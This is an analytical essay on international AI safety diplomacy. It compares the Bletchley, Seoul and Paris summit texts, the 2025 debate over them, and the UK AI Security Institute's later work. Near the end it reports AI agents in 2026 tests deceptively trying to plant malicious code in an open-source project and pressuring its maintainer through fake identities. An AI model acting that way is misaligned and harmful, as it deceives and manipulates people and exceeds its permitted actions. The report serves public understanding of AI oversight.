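# Was Bletchley the high-water mark of AI safety diplomacy? The 2025 debate and the evidence since

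## What governments signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

Governments have held summits on artificial intelligence (AI) at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. Geneva is due to host the next in June 2027. The Bletchley consensus is the view that the most advanced AI may cause catastrophic harm and that governments should study and manage the risk together. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to it at Bletchley.

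Fifteen months after Bletchley, the consensus reached there looked much weaker. The Paris summit's closing statement omitted catastrophic harm, and the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign it. Through 2025, analysts and journalists debated whether Bletchley was the high-water mark of AI safety diplomacy, and whether governments had abandoned its consensus, deferred it or never held it firmly. The documents are short and public, so the comparison can start with their wording.

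### The Bletchley Declaration

The British government, then led by Rishi Sunak, called the first summit to work out next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, according to the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK Government's announcement on 1 November (2023) emphasised the list of attending countries, which included the United States and China. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand joined it in October 2024.

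The first three paragraphs of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) cover the good that AI could do in health, education and science, then familiar worries such as bias, privacy and deceptive content. The fourth paragraph, which later arguments focus on, turns to frontier AI and names two routes to serious harm. Someone may misuse a powerful model on purpose, or the model may present "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning roughly that it does something other than what people wanted and they have trouble correcting it. That phrase covers the extreme case, loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, though the declaration never describes that case outright.

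The signatories were worried because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their capabilities hard to predict. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about models that make disinformation worse. In the document's strongest words, they acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, but they gave no probability or date.

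The signatories at Bletchley were more definite about the risks than about what they would do, and their firmest commitment was to meet again in 2024. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop risk-based policies in each country, recognizing that national approaches may differ. To support the first goal, Britain commissioned the review that became the International AI Safety Report. The declaration assigned developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. The word "appropriate" appears nine times in the text, including in the central pledge to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks.

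### Seoul and the promise of thresholds

Governments met again in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024 and agreed three texts, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects on one page. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed a general declaration and an annex on research, the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The next day, a larger group of ministers agreed the third text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Companies made separate safety pledges at the summit.

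The ministers' statement matters most here because in it governments agreed to work together on thresholds for severe risk, a question the Bletchley signatories had left open. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* explained that a threshold is the point at which the risks from a model would be unacceptable without safeguards. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* gave the building of biological and chemical weapons as an example. If testers found that a model gave an amateur real help with such a weapon, a threshold agreed in advance would require the developer to add safeguards or hold the model back. Without one, each company and each government would decide for itself what the finding meant. The ministers also promised to make their safety testing methods compatible, and they aimed to have proposals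 on thresholds ready for discussion by the Paris summit.

This was still a promise of future work, and governments set no threshold at Seoul. But it was narrower and easier to check than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, because it had a specific subject and a rough deadline.

China signed none of the three texts. Brazil and Ireland, which had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, were also missing from the ministers' list, while Mexico and New Zealand were on it. The list had 27 countries and the European Union in total. China's absence mattered most because thresholds are supposed to apply to whoever builds the most capable models, and a scheme without China would leave out the American developers' main rival.

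### Paris, clause by clause

France and India chaired the third meeting on 10 and 11 February 2025, and the hosts changed its name from a safety summit to the AI Action Summit. On the opening day, Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) reported that the first two summits had dealt largely with existential risks, while this one would cover climate, inequality and bias.

The closing text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, or the Paris statement. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft dated 30 January that already contained very little about risk. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that EU member states had endorsed the statement by the evening of 6 February. After the summit, Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reported that the final version was identical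 to the leaked draft. If so, the frontier risks had been taken out at least twelve days before the summit closed, so their omission was not a last-minute concession to Washington, and any changes the Americans and the British requested after 30 January were not adopted.

The Paris statement omits the Bletchley Declaration's entire fourth paragraph. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford singled out the missing sentence on misuse and control, which France had agreed to in 2023. The statement also drops the words "catastrophic" and "frontier", the references to cybersecurity and biotechnology, the special responsibility of developers to test their most powerful systems, and the joint agenda on frontier risk. It doesn't mention the Seoul thresholds, although ministers had meant to prepare them for the Paris summit. The word "risks" appears only once, for the risks that AI poses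 to "information integrity", which in practice means false and misleading content.

The Paris statement kept safety as a general value. The signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", and they listed safety among the subjects for a "global reflection", alongside gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. They also commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their part in international cooperation on AI safety, and noted the voluntary commitments made there. In diplomatic drafting, "note" is about the weakest form of acknowledgement. The Australian Government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) nonetheless described the new statement as building on the earlier declarations, and nothing in the wording contradicts that. The Paris signatories didn't repeat what they had said at Bletchley, but they didn't withdraw any of it either.

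Their additions were mostly about access, work and energy. Nine countries, among them France, India, Germany and Kenya, launched a platform to provide shared data, open tools and technical help for public-interest AI. The International Energy Agency was to run an observatory on AI's energy use, and a network of other observatories would track AI's effects on jobs. The signatories also wanted to prevent a few companies from dominating the market. Less of this was new than the title suggests. The Bletchley signatories had already written about inclusion, the digital divide and help for developing countries, and the Seoul ministers had put "inclusivity" in the name of their statement. The platform and the attention to AI's environmental cost were new.

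### Who signed in Paris

Press and think-tank counts of the countries that signed the Paris statement run from 58 to 61. The Élysée, the French president's office, caused some of the confusion. Its first English release, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), had 73 numbered entries, which included the United Nations, the software company Hugging Face and a European consumer group as well as states. It listed Estonia twice and omitted Cambodia, so it named 57 different states. Agence France-Presse, in The Standard's *Vance puts Europe China on notice over AI regulation*, reported that the French also removed Montenegro and a second mention of Sweden.

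The corrected list in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) names 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the same names in English. That makes 60 signatories, which probably explains why BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports 60 countries. The count of 61 countries plus the two bodies in Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* is harder to reconcile with the list. It may predate the corrections. A few countries may also have signed late, since the Élysée told Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill of Reuters that others could still join in the hours after the event. The official list supports a figure of 58 countries, and three more would not change any comparison between the summits.

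Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 22 are on that list, including China. The six missing are the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the Philippines. The last four absences are weak evidence of an objection, since Brazil and Ireland did not join the ministerial statement in Seoul but later signed in Paris.

### The British and American refusals

Britain gave its reasons for refusing to sign on the day and repeated them over the next five months. The prime minister's spokesman said that the government agreed with much of the text but found too little in it on national security's harder questions about AI and too little "practical clarity on global governance". Vallance (2025), a minister, gave Parliament the same explanation on 26 February in *Artificial Intelligence*. In March, Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, added that British negotiators had sought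 wording that balanced opportunity with security but had failed to agree on every part. When Baroness Kramer asked in the House of Lords in April which words the government had wanted removed, Vallance offered to write to her with the details (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2025). In July another minister, Twycross (2025), answered a different peer's question about the refusal in a letter that repeated the February explanation almost word for word.

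Taken at face value, the government's complaint was that the Paris statement was too weak on danger, which would make the refusal a defence of something like the Bletchley position. The government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days after the summit, which fits the emphasis on security. But the explanation is thin, because ministers never said in these answers what they would have added on security, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the statement that the government disagreed with. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* reports that a spokesman also told reporters the text failed to reflect British policy on "opportunity and security". The word "opportunity" suggests the American complaint about regulation at least as much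 as the Bletchley position.

Some suspected at the time that Britain had refused to sign the Paris declaration because the United States had. The Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* reported that Starmer's office denied this and that his spokesperson claimed not to know the American position. On the same day, Britain joined the summit's coalition for sustainable AI and backed a statement on cybersecurity. This slightly supports the government's account, because it makes it unlikely that Britain refused the declaration out of dislike for the word "sustainable".

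The Americans reportedly could not accept the words "sustainable" and "inclusive". The evidence for this is weaker, because the United States published no reasons at the time. According to a report in The Times, which Storyfa republished as *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, the Trump administration opposed the language about inclusive and sustainable AI and had pushed to remove it. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* also reported American concerns about the wording. Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris, which attacked excessive regulation, is consistent with these reports but does not confirm them. None of the reports mentions an American request for stronger language on catastrophic risk.

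The Law Gazette concluded that the two governments had refused to sign for contrary reasons. Their reasons were different but may have been compatible, since a statement with less about sustainability and more about national security might have suited both.

### Four measures of a high-water mark

The summits rank differently depending on how one measures the "high-water mark". The measure could be how strongly a text states the risk, whether both the United States and China signed it (most of the leading developers work in one or the other), how many countries signed it, or what it bound anyone to do.

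All four measures are based on documents. A signature is good evidence of what a government was willing to endorse on a particular day, alongside the others present, but poor evidence of what its ministers believed and no evidence of what they did afterwards. It also reflects the position of the government in office at the time. The Biden administration signed at Bletchley and Seoul, and the Trump administration had been in office for three weeks when it declined to sign in Paris.

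| Measure | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Paris statement, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the warning | "Catastrophic" harm, from misuse or problems of control | "Severe" risks, including biological and chemical weapons | Risks to information integrity only |
| United States and China | Both signed | United States only | China only |
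| Countries | 28, and the EU (New Zealand joined later) | 27, and the EU | 58, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| Undertakings, none of them legally binding | Shared research, national policies, another summit | Joint work on risk thresholds and compatible testing | Public-interest AI platform, observatories on energy and jobs |

The Bletchley declaration has the strongest warning of the three and is the only one that both the United States and China signed. Paris had twice as many signatory countries as Bletchley, and *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, called the Paris statement the most inclusive of the three. The analysis overstates the increase from Seoul, because it counts only the 11 signatories of the leaders' declaration there and leaves out those of the ministers' statement. More importantly, the Paris statement does not address frontier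 risk, so its number of signatories measures support for AI summits more than support for AI safety.

The fourth row counts against the view that Bletchley was the peak, because the Bletchley signatories committed to very little. The most specific promise about frontier risk in any of these documents came six months later in Seoul, from a group that did not include China, and the Paris statement did not mention it.

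## What analysts and officials argued in 2025

Hardly anyone who wrote about the Paris summit disputed that frontier risk was no longer central to the agenda. They disagreed over whether governments had abandoned the Bletchley consensus, set it aside temporarily or never really held it. Some, including the American vice president, welcomed the change.

Most of these people wrote within a few weeks of the Paris summit, and several had attended it or worked on AI risk for a living. Their accounts are good evidence of what happened there but weaker evidence of what governments would do next. Supporters and critics of the summit describe much the same event, so the basic facts are fairly secure.

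### The case that governments abandoned Bletchley

Before the Paris summit opened, Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* called it critical to showing that leaders were still committed to the process. The summit went badly by that standard.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at the University of Cambridge, attended the Paris summit and described it in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. He wrote that discussion of risk was "not so much deprioritised as excised". The organisers gave the new International AI Safety Report a back room. Other groups hastily booked hotels around the city for sessions on security threats and on safety frameworks, which are companies' published plans for testing their models and for responding if the models prove dangerous. CSIS noted that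 companies used the summit's stage to show off products and that none presented its framework there. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* reports that Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, said the closing statement completely ignored the consensus reached at Bletchley.

The claim that safety was "excised" describes the main hall better than the whole week. One of the five French workstreams was "trust, safety and security", according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). There were also about 100 side events, some organised by the French government, and CSIS found that their subjects included loss of control. Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society group, told Axios she was confident that the important conversations about safety were happening, even if the official events produced nothing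 tangible (*"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025).

The "science fiction" remark is also ambiguous. Xinhua's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025) quotes Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for AI, as saying it was time to move "from science fiction to the real world of application of AI". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer both took this as a dismissal of existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Bouverot may have meant only that AI should be demystified for the public, since the AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* uses nearly the same phrase in a passage on that subject. But people who had come to discuss loss of control could reasonably think she was referring to their concerns.

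Six months later Jakub Kraus, a journalist who had worked at an AI policy advocacy group, argued in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025) that Paris was part of a wider retreat. His best evidence came from the G7, a group of seven large democracies. In 2023 the G7 had written a code of conduct that asked developers to test for biological threats and evaluate the risk of models that replicate themselves. Kraus pointed out that the G7 leaders' June 2025 statement on AI and prosperity never used the word "safety".

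The G7 (2025) text supports his view. The word "safe" appears only once, in the title of a 2024 plan for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI at work. In 2025 the leaders twice described the AI they wanted as "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" instead, which looks deliberate. But they also promised to raise awareness of the reporting scheme for the 2023 code, so they kept the code. The statement is about helping small firms adopt AI, so one wouldn't expect it to discuss bioweapons. The choice of subject is evidence of the leaders' priorities, but weaker evidence than a decision to withdraw something would be.

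Kraus's other two examples are less relevant to Bletchley because neither concerned catastrophic harm from frontier models. At the 2024 Munich Security Conference, companies signed a pledge to protect that year's elections from AI-generated deception. It expired in December, and nobody replaced it in 2025. NATO, the Western military alliance, moved from drafting a standard for responsible AI to a plan for adopting new technology within 24 months of identifying a need. Both cases support the claim that officials had become less concerned about AI risk in general. Kraus also conceded a fair number of counter-examples, including joint testing by several AI safety institutes and a first AI dialogue between Britain and China, but considered them increasingly the exception.

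### The case that they had only put it off

Wildeford, a forecaster and himself a strong critic of the summit, warned that same week against reading too much into it. He argued that the consensus on AI had been very different each year from 2022 to 2025, and he expected it to be quite different again in 2026. He therefore thought that people who now considered safety concerns obsolete were probably overcorrecting. He compared this to COVID, when people first dismissed the virus and then predicted it would permanently transform society, and were wrong both times.

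Wildeford's argument extrapolates from a short record. Three changes of mood in four years are a reason to expect another but give little indication of its direction, and he named no mechanism that would bring governments back to frontier risk in particular. Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that a major security incident involving a powerful future model might raise concern among several governments at once, because no leading state wants criminals or terrorists to be able to use such a model to attack its infrastructure.

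Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, of the French AI risk organisation SaferAI, saw grounds for hope in Britain's refusal to sign. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), they noted that Britain had complained that the text contained too little on national security, and that it was still funding AISI and safety research through ARIA, its agency for high-risk science. They wrote that together these could be read as a willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had also said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, as quoted by Ó hÉigeartaigh.

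The best reply came in November from Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). She read the refusal as the moment when Britain's alignment with new American priorities became clear, and cited the renaming of AISI days later as the next step. She could draw on nine months of British conduct, while Campos and Touzet had only days. But much of what she said Britain had dropped was work on bias, fairness and harm to individuals, and a government could give that up and still believe that frontier AI might cause a catastrophe. Her evidence shows that Britain narrowed its idea of AI risk and moved closer to Washington, but it could have done both and still kept the core of what it wrote in 2023. She allowed that the change might be temporary.

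### The case that the consensus was never firm

Within weeks of the first summit, the Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* described the declaration as "a rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". It reasoned that all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had already agreed a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and that Bletchley had added no new global mechanism. After the Paris summit, Santucci wrote in *Paris AI Action Summit* that the whole series had left him with an impression of political posturing without a genuine pledge.

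The comparison with UNESCO is unfair in one respect. The United States was outside the organisation in 2021, and the recommendation dealt with ethics in general, so Bletchley was new both in its subject and in having the support of the two main AI powers. The point about mechanisms is harder to answer from the declaration alone, because it depends on what came afterwards. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), published shortly before the Paris summit, credited the first two summits with the scientific report, the national institutes and the companies' promises to write safety frameworks. It also suggested that meeting regularly had put pressure on people to deliver. The Lowy commentary had already judged that a side agreement on testing companies' models, reached at Bletchley by a smaller group without China, might have more substance than the declaration.

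The Carnegie Endowment (2023) was far more positive about the first summit and described diplomatic breakthroughs. But its staff had worked with the British government on the event, so it was partly judging its own work.

If the sceptics were right, the Paris summit was less of a reversal than it looked, because governments had promised little in 2023 and could shift their focus in 2025 without breaking commitments.

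### The case that Paris was a correction

JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he made four points: American AI would remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and policy would favour workers. He also said that those most eager for safety rules were often companies that already led the market, and that governments should ask whether such rules would protect the public or the incumbents.

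The worry is reasonable in general, since fixed compliance costs hurt small firms more. Wildeford, who agreed with much of the speech, replied that the worry does not fit this industry, where large technology companies mostly lobby against regulation. Even when a company gains from a rule, the danger the rule addresses may be real.

Vance did not quite dismiss danger. He promised to stop adversaries from attaining AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people", and near the end he said that not all concerns about safety "go out the window". He did not mention the possibility of a model that its own developers cannot control. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, praised him for rejecting European-style precautionary regulation. That is a fair description of his target, since he spent much more of the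 speech on European internet law than on anything in the Bletchley Declaration.

France made a different argument, and had been making it for longer. On the Washington AI Network Podcast in July 2024, Bouverot explained why the summit's name no longer included the word "safety". Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* quotes her as saying that the word tends to focus attention on the risks. The organisers wanted a wider conversation, and involved more than 700 stakeholders in their working groups. They reported that people around the world did not want to be passive consumers of AI. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* presented this approach as building on Bletchley and Seoul.

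Velasco and colleagues had warned in advance that a wider agenda, with subjects not specific to the most capable models, would bring in many more companies and countries, along with older disputes such as the one over social media. They added that the UN, the OECD and the G7 already had forums for most of these subjects. Ó hÉigeartaigh complained that discussion of AI's present harms was muted in Paris too. If so, the summit fell short by the standard of the French argument itself.

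The fullest defence of the Paris summit's outcome was a blog post, *The Paris AI Summit: A Diplomatic Failure or a Strategic Success?* CADE's *Paris AI Action Summit shifts focus to innovation, employment, and public good* attributes it to Jovan Kurbalija, the director of DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats. Kurbalija agreed with critics that Paris had ended the Bletchley narrative, but he considered this an achievement because governments could now turn from speculative long-term risks to jobs, consumer protection and the market power of a few firms. John Tasioulas and his Oxford colleagues Cofone and Green took a middle position in *The Paris AI Summit*, welcoming the move away from talk of existential threats but calling the summit a missed opportunity.

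Kurbalija's argument depends on treating the risks named at Bletchley as both distant and speculative. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, was more careful. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), he called existential risk far-fetched and argued that Paris offered a chance to marginalise it once and for all. But he considered amateur bioweapons, cyberattacks and disinformation urgent, and he wanted public bodies to go on testing models for them. He therefore accepted one of the Bletchley Declaration's two routes to harm, misuse, and rejected the other, loss of control.

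### Trump, or something older?

Kraus called the change of administration in Washington a major factor in the retreat. President Biden's officials had led much of the earlier diplomacy, including talks with China. Trump's officials distrusted multilateral bodies, resented foreign rules on American technology companies, and suspected that "AI safety" often meant left-wing social policy. Other governments that wanted good relations with Washington had reason to stop raising AI safety.

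He also saw that this could not explain France. In 2022 France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but by late 2023 it was working with Germany and Italy to keep binding rules for those models out of the Act. Kraus traced the change to Mistral, a French AI company that raised €105 million in June 2023. One of its co-founders, the former minister Cédric O, warned that compliance costs could kill the company. In July 2024, well before the American election, Pouget (2024) urged France to sharpen its alternative vision in *France’s AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*. France therefore signed the Bletchley Declaration at about the same time as it fought binding rules in Brussels, which supports the view that the consensus was soft.

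The drafting of the Paris statement also suggests that Washington was not the main cause there. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times reported during the summit that the Americans had insisted on no mention of existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio and Tasin, 2025) described the same objections. The French kept the environment and the UN in the text. They did leave out existential risk, but it was already missing from the leaked January draft.

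The timing suggests that different parts of the retreat had different causes. France changed the summit's agenda for its own reasons, while the G7 statement and the new instructions to the American institute came after Trump's return. Kraus listed the pressures without trying to estimate how much each one mattered, and he probably could not have done so.

This affects how likely the shift was to reverse. The part that came from the White House could change with an election, or sooner if the president changed his mind. The older pressures are harder to reverse. Kraus cited an estimate that the United States had roughly 75% of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China 15%. Governments that share the rest will worry about falling further behind, whoever the US president is. Commercial and military rewards also grow as the models improve. The main thing that could outweigh these pressures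 is a higher estimate of the danger, prompted by an incident or by the models' capabilities.

The American objections were also fairly specific. Most concerned regulation, speech and international bodies, so a text that avoided these might win American support. Nawar's *Global AI governance at a crossroads* reports that Washington did endorse the New Delhi declaration a year later. That text, however, was voluntary and covered much more than safety.

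### A separate process or two tracks

Given the American position, Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against trying to restore Bletchley's goals at the next summit, in India. He thought that combining extreme risk with inclusion and economic growth would set the communities behind each cause against one another and produce watered-down results. He wanted a separate process confined to the most advanced models. It would begin with the American and British institutes testing models together before release. Other allies would join later, and countries on good terms with both sides, such as Singapore, might help bring in China. He expected the Trump administration to accept a narrow process more readily because it would involve less regulation across society.

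Campos and Touzet preferred to keep the summits but split them into two tracks, an idea they took from Velasco and colleagues at Oxford. Under the Oxford plan, countries with leading AI capabilities would meet with the main companies to discuss the governance of advanced AI, while a wider group would discuss public benefits. The past, present and next hosts would coordinate the agenda over several years so that no government could change the subject alone, and a small permanent staff would keep track of earlier promises. The Oxford memo has 30 authors, from institutions including Google DeepMind and Tsinghua University, and notes that they did not all agree with every recommendation.

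The plan might not have changed the outcome in Paris. Hosts would "retain final authority over their summit's deliverables", so France could have held a first track on frontier risk and still published the same closing statement. Parallel tracks were also not new, since the earlier summits had run a large one that included China and a smaller one for American allies. Ó hÉigeartaigh's process avoids the problem of host control but depends on Washington from the start. China would join late, if at all, even though its participation was what most distinguished Bletchley.

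As a fallback if two tracks failed, Campos and Touzet proposed a new forum modelled on early nuclear diplomacy. The 1955 Geneva conference brought Soviet and Western scientists together over civilian nuclear power, and Campos and Touzet argue that this shared interest opened the way to talks on safety. The precedent is encouraging but awkward for critics of the Paris summit, because Macron's summit was also roughly a conference about benefits. Torchio and Tasin, of the European Policy Centre in Brussels, wanted Europe to stay engaged with the summits, but some European officials told CSIS that they might ask for the summits to end.

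### Forecasts that later events can check

Several of these authors committed themselves, in passing, to claims about the future.

| Author | Forecast or expectation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wildeford | The consensus on AI in 2026 will be quite different from that of 2025 | A clear change in what governments say and do |
| Wildeford | India will by default repeat the mistakes of Paris | A New Delhi text with little on frontier risk |
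| Ó hÉigeartaigh | Washington will accept cooperation more easily if it covers only the security of advanced models | American agreements of that kind |
| Ó hÉigeartaigh | A major AI security incident may revive concern | New policy soon after an incident |
| Campos and Touzet | Britain and the EU could form a bloc on AI risk management | A joint arrangement between them |
| MacCarthy | Paris is an opportunity to marginalise existential risk for good | Officials who stop discussing it |
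| Kraus | If serious threats arrive, governments may lack the institutions and the time to respond | Improvised national measures in place of joint ones |

Wildeford's first forecast is the easiest to satisfy because he did not say which way the mood would turn, so a further move away from safety would fulfill it as well as a return would. The expectations of MacCarthy and Ó hÉigeartaigh can be tested more precisely. Both thought governments would keep worrying about cyberattacks and biological weapons, so renewed attention to those would not favor either view. Renewed official concern about loss of control would count against MacCarthy.

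## What became of the institutes, the scientific report and the company pledges

The bodies that the first two summits produced mostly stayed open, kept their funding and continued to work on the risks named in 2023. That is some evidence that governments did not abandon the Bletchley consensus in 2025, but a single government can keep an institute going. The London institute's continued work is good evidence that Britain still worried about frontier AI, but it does little to show that the United States and China agreed with Britain or with each other.

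### The renaming of 14 February 2025

Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name of the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said AISI would gain a criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and other parts of the national security community. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change", which could only be true if it had done little on bias or freedom of speech before.

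The press release never mentions loss of control. Its examples of serious risk are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, all of which involve people misusing AI. Anyone who read only the press release could have concluded that Britain had kept the Bletchley warning about misuse but dropped the one about loss of control.

Kyle filled the gap ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) cited the first International AI Safety Report and wrote that risks might come from malicious users and also "from the models themselves" acting without human direction. He added that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but that Britain must not ignore them. He had also told AISI to test models from any country, whether open or closed. Work on bias would continue elsewhere in his department, through a competition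 for technical remedies and a programme on AI assurance (checking that systems are fit to use).

The letter is a better guide to the institute's remit than the press release, because Kyle wrote it to the committee that scrutinised his department, while the press release was partly meant to promote economic growth. But its commitment is still weak, since the passage on the models themselves comes at the very end and assigns no team or money to the problem.

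### How much had the institute lost?

Some observers thought the new name changed almost nothing. In the Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti argued that AISI had always worked mainly on extreme risks such as biological weapons and cyber threats. The centre is part of ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours faster adoption of technology, and Bhatti wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" instead, so she had no stake in defending AISI's record. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said in the government's release that the institute had focused on security from the start.

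The official remit had been wider. Rishi Sunak had promised in 2023 that the institute would explore everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Its work still covered AI's wider effects on society when Kyle renamed it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. He said it was unclear who would deal with them if AISI did not. Kyle's letter gave a partial answer, a competition for technical remedies, but that is a poor substitute for an institute that can examine models before their release.

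Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, worried about the defence partnership rather than the loss of the work on bias. She saw the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to military use of frontier AI, and feared that evaluators would declare unsafe systems safe after superficial testing. She also wanted evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships. The concern was fair, because the government had announced a deal with Anthropic on AI in public services in the same press release, although a different unit had negotiated it. Her fear about military systems went further than the announcement. Kyle described the defence laboratory's role as helping to assess what advanced models could do in dual-use science, which is different from approving a weapon.

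Rachovitsa made the most detailed case that AISI had narrowed its focus. She found that it had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials and removed references to unequal outcomes and harm to individual welfare. In her view, AISI and its American counterpart now worked only on security, which she defined as protecting AI systems from outside threats and malicious actors. She thought AISI's new research agenda left little room for work on how AI influences people. That claim was close to a forecast, and a report AISI published the following month is some evidence against it.

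### AISI after the change

Ministers did not use the budget to wind the institute down, though that would have been the simplest way to do it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs AISI, allotted it £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). The department said this would maintain current operations, but inflation would erode a flat sum, so the plan implied that the institute would stay the same size or shrink slightly. In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million, equal to two years of the planned budget (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

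By July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and employed over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT (2026). It had access agreements with the major developers, and it says its grants for outside research total more than £15 million. Several other national institutes use Inspect, its free software for running tests. These figures measure activity, and DSIT has reason to praise its own institute, but they rule out the idea that AISI survived in name only.

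Work on societal effects seems to have continued in a reduced form. In December 2025 AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, based on two years of testing. Its subjects included human influence, cyber security, chemistry and biology, according to the UK government (2025). Rachovitsa had expected work on influence to be squeezed out, and she may have been too pessimistic, although some of the tests predate the institute's new name. She was right about bias and discrimination. Kyle had removed them from the remit, and the government did not list them among the report's subjects.

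AISI's findings on loss of control became much more worrying within a year. The Trends Report covered autonomous behaviour, but UKTN (2025) reported that none of the models tested had shown signs of harmful or spontaneous behaviour. In late July 2026 AISI ran what it regarded as routine cyber tests on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) built by Anthropic and OpenAI. Dunton (2026) reported that agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to approve the code. AISI said that no harm resulted, but its own precautions had also failed, because it had left the agents connected to the internet.

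AISI itself disclosed the incident, and Dunton quotes its description of the behaviours as "novel and potentially deceptive". The danger came from the models themselves, a possibility Kyle had raised in his letter, so an institute concerned only with outside attackers would have had little reason to dwell on these behaviours.

On 29 November AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote to the prime minister about the risk of losing control of AI in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their judgement that existing safety techniques have "significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems. Though "highly uncertain", they believed that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability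 to oversee and control it, partly because companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. The letter is more direct than the Bletchley Declaration, which referred to "issues of control", and it came from the body that had supposedly moved on from such questions.

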